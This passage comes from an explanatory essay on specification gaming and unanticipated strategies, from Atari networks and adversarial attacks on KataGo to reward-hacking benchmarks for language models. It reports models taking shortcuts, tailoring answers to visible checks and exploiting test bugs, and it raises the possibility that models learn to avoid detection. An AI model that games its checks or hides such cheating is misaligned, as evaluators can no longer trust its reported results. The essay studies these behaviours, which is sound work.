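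| Frostbite | Ice floes lined up and motionless | 5,431 → 198 | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 |
| Boxing | Player coloured red | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| Breakout | Paddle and ball coloured red | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Space Invaders | Shields moved by three pixels | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |

In Pong, the computer-controlled opponent always moves its paddle up or down towards the ball, so the paddle's height is a good guide to the ball's height. Networks learn to rely on the opponent's paddle, and they fail when the opponent stops moving, even though the ball is still in plain view.

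In Kangaroo, the player controls a mother kangaroo who is supposed to climb to her joey but also earns points by punching monkeys. When the monkeys were removed, the climb was safe, but the trained networks scored almost nothing. Blüml and colleagues note that networks in this game favour fighting over the rescue. The score had rewarded this throughout training, so removing the monkeys exposed the same kind of gap between the reward and the intended goal as in CoastRunners.

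The researchers also had about 130 people play one of 15 games each. They practised for 10 to 15 minutes, played the original for another 15 as a test, and then played a changed version for 15 more. To compare people with networks, the researchers calculated

change = [(M′ − R′) − (M − R)] / |M − R|

M and R are the scores of the player and of random play in the original game, and M′ and R′ are their scores in the changed game. For example, if a player scores 100 in the original game and 40 in the changed one, while random play scores 20 in both, the change is (20 − 80)/80, or −75%.

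People improved in 13 of the 15 games. They did slightly worse in Bank Heist, where the change added police cars that chase the player, and clearly worse in Ms. Pac-Man, where it altered the maze. Among the ordinary networks, IMPALA's performance fell the least, but it still fell by more than half in 10 games.

These figures probably overstate the difference between people and networks. The researchers chose changes that had harmed most networks' performance and that they expected people to handle well. People also always played the changed version last, after extra practice, and could keep learning during the test, while the networks' weights stayed fixed. The study still shows that a high Atari score is poor evidence that a network has learned the intended task. Training in one unchanging game does not discourage a network from relying on a colour or an opponent's habit that helps it win.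 Even a different start can disrupt a policy, as it did for the Q\*bert network that exploited a bug.

Blüml and colleagues also tested networks that receive a description of the objects instead of the picture. New colours made little difference to these networks, but most changes to how the game works still affected them. The players least affected used decision trees, which choose an action by checking a series of yes-or-no conditions about the objects. Their performance fell by less than 30% in nine of the 15 games.

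### Beating KataGo with bad Go

Atari networks usually face the same opponents throughout training. In self-play, the opponent improves and tries to win, which should expose the network's weaknesses. Wang and colleagues tested whether it does by training networks, called adversaries, to beat KataGo.

An adversary started with random weights and played against a fixed copy of KataGo. It learned only from its own moves, so it did not learn to imitate KataGo. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers could run this network on any position but could not inspect its weights. Training began against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones, with more search.

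The first adversary exploited the rule that a game of Go ends when both players pass. The adversary left a few stones in areas that KataGo seemed to control. KataGo passed as if it had won, but under the scoring rules for computer Go those stones cost it the territory. This adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search. After the researchers added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, the adversary lost all 1,000 games against the protected version.

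They repeated the training against this version, and the new adversary found a more serious weakness. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling all the empty points next to it. The adversary got KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo usually rated its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, and often did not detect the danger until one move before the capture.

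The adversary beat KataGo, which beats professionals, but it was otherwise a poor player and lost to human amateurs. The wins form a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. KataGo's results against professionals measure its usual strength, but not how well it plays against an opponent that looks for its weaknesses.

A person can carry out the attack without a computer's help. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He even won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a professional would almost never lose. People have used the same method to beat other leading Go programs, including Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo.

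### Defences that new adversaries overcame

After the discovery, KataGo's developer started some of its training games from positions with such rings. These made up only 0.08% of the games at first, but the original adversary soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved KataGo, and it began to win again with a slightly different ring.

Tseng and colleagues tested later versions of KataGo and tried two further defences. In the first, KataGo and an adversary took turns training against each other for nine rounds. KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. In the second, they used a vision transformer instead of a convolutional network to test whether convolution had caused the weakness.

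The table gives the adversaries' results. The amount of search is the number of simulations KataGo ran before each move. Tseng and colleagues estimate that 64 simulations per move are enough to make KataGo stronger than any human.

| Version of KataGo | Adversary | KataGo's search | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, no defence | Original ring attack | None | 100% |
| 2022, no defence | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97.3% |
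| 2022, no defence | Original ring attack | 10 million | 72% |
| May 2023, trained on ring positions | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023, more such training | New "gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| December 2023, more such training | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024, still more such training | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | New ring attack | 512 | 81% |
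| After nine rounds | Ninth-round adversary | 65,536 | 42% |

In the gift attack, KataGo gives away two stones as if it could capture one in return. The rules forbid that capture because it would repeat an earlier position, and the adversary uses this to rescue a group of its own stones that was effectively captured. KataGo's input marks moves that break this rule, so it has the information to avoid the mistake.

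More search helped but was not a complete defence. With 10 million simulations per move, which take over an hour even on powerful home computers, KataGo still lost most of its games. The nine rounds of training also helped. The final version beat nearly all earlier adversaries when it searched, but a new adversary learned to beat it with less than 5% of the computing power used to train it. The final version had learned to handle only the particular rings it had met, although people find the differences between rings unimportant.

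The vision transformer also lost to ring attacks, so convolution cannot be the whole explanation. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is responsible. In self-play, KataGo's opponent is a copy that misjudges rings in the same way, so it seldom exploits the mistake. This is plausible, but they did not test a strong Go program trained without self-play, which would be a more direct test.

The attacks took a lot of effort to find. Training the ring adversary took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness in the three years that players had used the program. Opponents who simply try to play well are unlikely to discover the attack, though it is easy to copy once someone has found it.

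### New games without instructions

A harder test of adaptation is a game that the player has never seen. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026) released such a test, *ARC-AGI-3*, in March 2026. It consists of small interactive environments, all of which people can solve. They come without instructions, so a player has to find out by acting how each one works and what its goal is.

At first, the best of the leading AI models, Claude Opus 4.6, scored only 0.50%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July. On 3 September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with another, according to the foundation's report *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). A harness is the software that passes observations to a model and carries out its chosen actions.

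The foundation uses the standard harness to compare models from different companies. The other harness used OpenAI's own methods for managing context, the record of earlier events that the model can use when it chooses an action. The same model scored much higher with this second harness, so the software around a model can contribute a lot to the result, as search does in AlphaZero.

These scores show rapid progress in learning unfamiliar games, but not in learning from scratch. Companies first train such models on enormous amounts of text, much of it written by people, and then on many kinds of task. ARC-AGI-3 gives players no instructions, but these models, like its human players and Dubey's, already know about objects, goals, puzzles and other games. DQN, by contrast, began each Atari game with random weights and had to learn even what the joystick moved.

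## What these results show about unanticipated machine strategies

Researchers often use strange results from games, such as the boat that circled for points, to support a general claim about AI. They expect more capable systems to find strategies that nobody foresaw, and they expect some of those strategies to be unwanted. The argument has three premises:

1. Training tries out behaviour that the designers did not consider.
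2. The score covers only part of what the designers want.
3. Designers often cannot predict the result in detail without running the training.

The first premise has the best support. Evolution and reinforcement learning both vary behaviour at random and keep what scores well, so a program can find a strategy that has never occurred to anyone. Move 37 and box surfing in hide-and-seek surprised the people who built the programs.

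The second premise depends on the task. The designer of a chess program wants only wins, so an unforeseen way of winning is welcome. But most tasks need a substitute score, or proxy. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) proves that if neither the proxy nor the true reward is constant, and the two do not rank all policies in the same order, then some change of policy raises the proxy return and lowers the true one. If only the exit matters in the corridor game, switching from the exit to the coin loop raises the score from 5 to 10 but defeats the purpose. The theorem does not show that training will find such a change.

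For the third premise, Lehman and colleagues cite a well-known result in computer science that the outcome of many programs can't be predicted without running them. The result doesn't prove that any particular training run is unpredictable. But chance alone can change what a network learns, as it did when four AlphaZero networks split evenly between two replies in the Ruy Lopez.

An unanticipated strategy can also depend on the machine's surroundings. Dharna and colleagues describe a 2002 experiment in which Bird and Layzell tried to evolve an electronic circuit that produced a steady rhythm. The fitness function rewarded any output that looked stable for two thousandths of a second. Evolution produced a radio receiver that picked up signals from nearby computers. Studying the program would not have revealed this, because the signals came from elsewhere in the laboratory.

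Together, the premises make it likely that some systems will find unwanted strategies, but they don't show that more capable systems will use them more often. A more capable player has more strategies available. For example, the corridor player that can count its moves collects eight coins before leaving. But a more capable player may also be good enough at the real task to need no shortcut, and only measurements can settle which effect is larger.

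### Who uses the argument

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Dario Amodei and colleagues listed reward hacking as one of five practical problems for AI research. One of their examples was a hypothetical cleaning robot that closes its eyes so that it detects no mess. They called for research on remedies such as limits on reward and "trip wires", deliberate loopholes that alert developers when a system uses one.

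By contrast, Lehman and colleagues, whose collection appeared in a journal in 2020, mainly wanted to show that evolution in a computer can be as inventive as evolution in nature. Their anecdotes cover faulty fitness functions and bugs, but also solutions that exceeded expectations and results that resembled living things.

Victoria Krakovna of Google DeepMind keeps a public list of specification-gaming cases, which many papers on the subject cite. A 2020 DeepMind article compares this behaviour to a student copying someone else's homework to get a good mark.

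In August 2026, Dharna and colleagues published 26 anecdotes representing the work of more than 100 researchers. Sixteen are newly documented accounts by the scientists involved. Dharna and colleagues argue that discoveries and exploits come from the same process, so their collection links the two more closely than the earlier ones did. Optimisation, they write, "does not distinguish between a brilliant insight and a clever loophole". They therefore expect that attempts to prevent all surprises would also prevent useful discoveries.

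These sources are not fully independent. Joel Lehman and Jeff Clune worked on both collections, and Krakovna is an author of the newer one.

### What a collection of anecdotes can prove

Lehman and colleagues asked for stories on mailing lists, received 90 submissions, and chose 32 for what they call a "greatest hits" collection. Nobody counted the projects in which nothing odd happened, so the rate of surprises is unknown. Ninety surprises would amount to 9% if the people on those lists had run 1,000 projects, but 0.09% if they had run 100,000. The newer collection doesn't give a failure rate either, but it leaves out most tests that researchers staged to provoke bad behaviour, so most of its cases arose during other research.

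Anecdotes can still prove that something is possible and show how it happens. Similar exploits have appeared under different training methods. In 1994, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures to move quickly, and some evolved into tall, rigid towers that gained speed by falling over. Dharna and colleagues report that reinforcement learning later produced closely related body designs. The problem is therefore less likely to lie in one algorithm.

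A rare strategy can also decide the result, because training keeps whatever scores best. Suppose that one new network in 10,000 uses a loophole. The chance that none of 100,000 networks uses it is about 0.005%, and selection can then spread it from a single network through the population. A low rate per attempt is therefore not very reassuring. But without knowing what share of projects this affects, nobody can say how much of a problem it is in practice.

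### Surprise depends on the observer

Lehman and colleagues define surprise as a large difference between an outcome and what the experimenter expected, so surprise depends on what the experimenter knew. They also warn of hindsight bias, which makes a result seem more predictable once someone has explained it.

One case in the newer collection shows that whether a machine's strategy counts as a discovery depends on what people already know. Reinforcement learning players in a repeated game found an extortion strategy, which pushes the opponent to cooperate while taking the larger share of the gains. Theorists had described such strategies only about ten years earlier. Dharna and colleagues point out that, with slightly different timing, people would have called this a machine discovery instead of a rediscovery.

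In the other case, the physicist Mario Krenn wrote a program to design experiments with entangled photons, particles of light with linked properties. He expected it to reach at most nine dimensions of entanglement with the equipment he allowed, but it found a design with ten. The program had rediscovered a technique from the early 1990s that Krenn had not known about.

But surprise can be useful evidence if researchers state their expectations in advance. Krenn had a definite limit in mind, and the result exceeded it. For safety, the most important observer is the person who sets the objective, because a loophole that person misses can do harm even if an expert elsewhere would have spotted it.

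An unanticipated strategy emerged when DeepMind trained a network to control a tokamak, an experimental fusion reactor that uses magnetic coils to hold extremely hot gas in place. The network kept the gas stable by using coils intended for another purpose, which put heavy mechanical strain on the machine. The plasma physicists knew this was a bad idea, but nobody had included the strain in the objective. After the physicists asked them not to use the strategy again, the researchers removed those coils from the network's available actions and retrained it. The retrained network controlled the gas without the strain.

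### Predicting the winner but not the moves

A spectator who cannot predict a champion's next move may still be able to predict that the champion will win. In *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins*, written during the match against Lee Sedol, the AI theorist Yudkowsky (2016) suggested that a game against a superhuman machine might look even to human experts until the machine won. He later added that AlphaGo's loss in the fourth game had at least partly invalidated this idea.

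People who can predict the result may not need to predict the strategy, provided the score measures everything they want. When it doesn't, they can predict only that the score will be high, and exploiting a loophole would also produce a high score. For example, the operators of the boat in CoastRunners could have predicted its points correctly and still been wrong about whether it would finish the race.

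Predictions of victory also depend on the conditions, as KataGo's losses to its adversaries showed. But the objection does show that designers could have foreseen some of the strategies that surprised them. A designer who knows that targets in a race reappear can check whether a player is likely to circle around them, and collections of past cases make such checks easier.

### Yudkowsky and Hanson on AlphaGo Zero

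How much designers can learn from earlier failures depends partly on how fast AI improves. Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson had long disagreed about that speed. Yudkowsky thought that one AI system might rapidly overtake the rest of the world, an event they called "foom". Hanson expected progress to come from many contributions across the economy.

Yudkowsky argued in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017) that AlphaGo Zero was evidence for his side of the debate. A single laboratory had simplified the program's design, discarded centuries of human Go knowledge, and reached superhuman play after three days of training. In about two years, Go programs went from never coming close to beating a professional to being far stronger than any human. This happened without an AI improving its own design, the process that had been central to Yudkowsky's case for rapid progress. He conceded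 that Go is a closed system that allows self-play and that AlphaGo was clearly not a general AI.

Hanson replied that computer science already had many simple tools that outperform people at particular tasks, such as sorting lists. He argued that one more such tool provided little evidence about systems with abilities as broad as those of a whole economy. He expected such systems to need complicated combinations of tools. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, examples of single innovations that greatly improve a system's performance could change his view.

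AlphaGo Zero's three days of training are weaker evidence for Yudkowsky's view than they seem, because it played centuries' worth of Go in that time. Few real tasks can be simulated that fast. AlphaGo Zero also rediscovered many human joseki (standard corner sequences), so some of the human knowledge it was trained without was sound.

Later language models are better evidence against Hanson because they can do many kinds of task. In a comment under Yudkowsky's post, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo wrote that much the same could be said of GPT-2 and GPT-3, two early OpenAI language models, which combined a simple standard design with a lot of computing power and outperformed more specialised programs. But these models learned from human-written text, so their success also fits Hanson's emphasis on accumulated human knowledge. The exchange is about how fast capability grows, and neither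 side's evidence shows how often a capable system will use a loophole.

### From game scores to language models

A program can easily play a game many times, and it gets an exact score after every attempt. With only a few tries at a real task, it would find fewer loopholes. But real aims are usually harder to measure than success in a game, so a program has more room to score well without achieving them. Developers can also recreate the conditions of a game with automatically graded tasks, and they now train language models partly by reinforcement learning on such tasks, especially in mathematics and programming.

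These models differ from the game-playing networks in three important ways:

- **Knowledge:** They have learned from human text what tests, rules and cheating are, while networks trained from scratch have no such knowledge.
- **Actions:** Many can write programs and run commands, while an Atari player has at most 18 actions.
- **Role of the score:** Most studies test finished models whose weights no longer change. A shortcut in such a test must therefore come from earlier training or from the model's reasoning during the task. In CoastRunners, the score that the boat exploited had itself trained the network.

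*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measured how often 13 language models took shortcuts in tasks such as cleaning data or making a program faster. Every task had an honest solution. The shortcuts included skipping required steps and tailoring an answer to the visible checks. Automatic rules identified the shortcuts from records of each run, and a manual check of 50 flagged runs confirmed 47. The table shows the share of runs with a shortcut for six of the models.

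| Model | Standard tasks | Harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 1.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0% | 1.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The harder tasks required more work but had the same shortcuts, and all 13 models took shortcuts more often on them. The increases for the two Claude models were too small to be statistically significant on their own. The pattern across models suggests that shortcuts become more common when honest solutions become more difficult, so a model that takes none on easy tasks may take some on harder ones.

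The two DeepSeek models provide the best evidence about the effect of reinforcement learning because they started from the same pretrained network. DeepSeek-V3 was then trained mainly on examples, and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning. Thaman found a large difference between their rates of shortcuts in all four groups of tasks, but acknowledged that their later training also differed in other ways. The two Claude models were also trained partly by reinforcement learning and took no shortcuts on the standard tasks, so reinforcement learning does not make a high rate of shortcuts inevitable.

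The rate of shortcuts also did not simply rise with ability. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest success rate of all the models on the standard tasks, 88.5%, and took no shortcuts, while o3 had a success rate of 87.9% but took shortcuts in more than a tenth of its runs. When Thaman protected the grading process and restricted access to files, the average rate of shortcuts fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the success rate hardly changed. Many of the shortcuts were thus easy to prevent once somebody had identified them.

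### Why the measured rates differ

*BAITBENCH* (2026) reported a much higher figure. It planted shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and had judges decide whether each submitted solution was reward hacking. The judges found reward hacking in 57.1% of their verdicts. A prompt that stressed valid solutions lowered the rate by only about six percentage points.

*BAITBENCH* and Thaman's study used different tasks, shortcuts and methods of counting, so the gap between their results does not mean that the models in *BAITBENCH* were several times as likely to cheat. For this reason, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of such research, warns against pooling the results of different tests into one rate. It also draws no general conclusion about how reward hacking changes as models get larger. The measurements confirm that reward hacking also occurs in language models, but they do not establish that it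 increases with capability.

In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), language models played series of text-based games with planted loopholes and kept a memory of earlier games. They often needed several games to find a loophole, but after using one they almost always did so again. This resembles reinforcement learning, except that the models' behavior changed through the memory while their weights stayed the same. The first use may not have caused the later ones, because a model prone to using loopholes would be more likely to use them both the first time and later.

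Çağatan and Zhao (2026) tested language models on small grid games in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*. Each game had a visible reward and a hidden measure of the designers' aim. In Boat Race, a player earns reward by stepping onto arrows, and the aim is to complete laps. GPT-5-mini ended up stepping on and off a single arrow, which the researchers call reward hacking. But Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps and earned more visible reward, 24.07 against GPT-5-mini's 9.43. GPT-5-mini's loop was a poor strategy by both measures, which makes it more like the Seaquest networks' local optimum than the winning circle in CoastRunners.

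In another game, the models took a shortcut through a hazardous area. GPT-5-mini earned a visible reward of 28.09 but scored only 13.39 on the hidden measure. This is a clearer case of a score that left out part of the aim. However, the researchers deliberately did not tell the models the aim, so some failures may have come from not knowing it. When they told another model to complete laps in Boat Race, its hidden score rose from −9.06 to 21.96, still less than half of what Qwen3-235B-Thinking achieved without being told.

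Çağatan and Zhao also used reinforcement learning to train smaller language models on the visible reward. The visible reward rose, but the hidden measure did not improve and sometimes got worse. According to the researchers, the models already played well enough to earn some reward, so they settled on a strategy before finding the safe one.

### A score that depends on how cheating counts

Reward hacking can also make it hard to tell what a model can do. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. It counted an attempt as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the test environment or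 used a strategy that the task did not allow. The table shows how much the result depends on how these attempts are treated.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement of the model's ability. Counting cheating as failure may underestimate a model that could have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success treats finding a loophole as doing the work. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating removes all the data for several long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide. METR adds that the wording of the prompts and instructions can also affect how often a model cheats.

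METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was obvious enough to detect. If a future model showed much less of it, METR might become more concerned, because the model could have learned to avoid detection. A drop in detected cheating would not by itself show that a model cheats less, just as a rising game score does not by itself show that a network is playing as intended.
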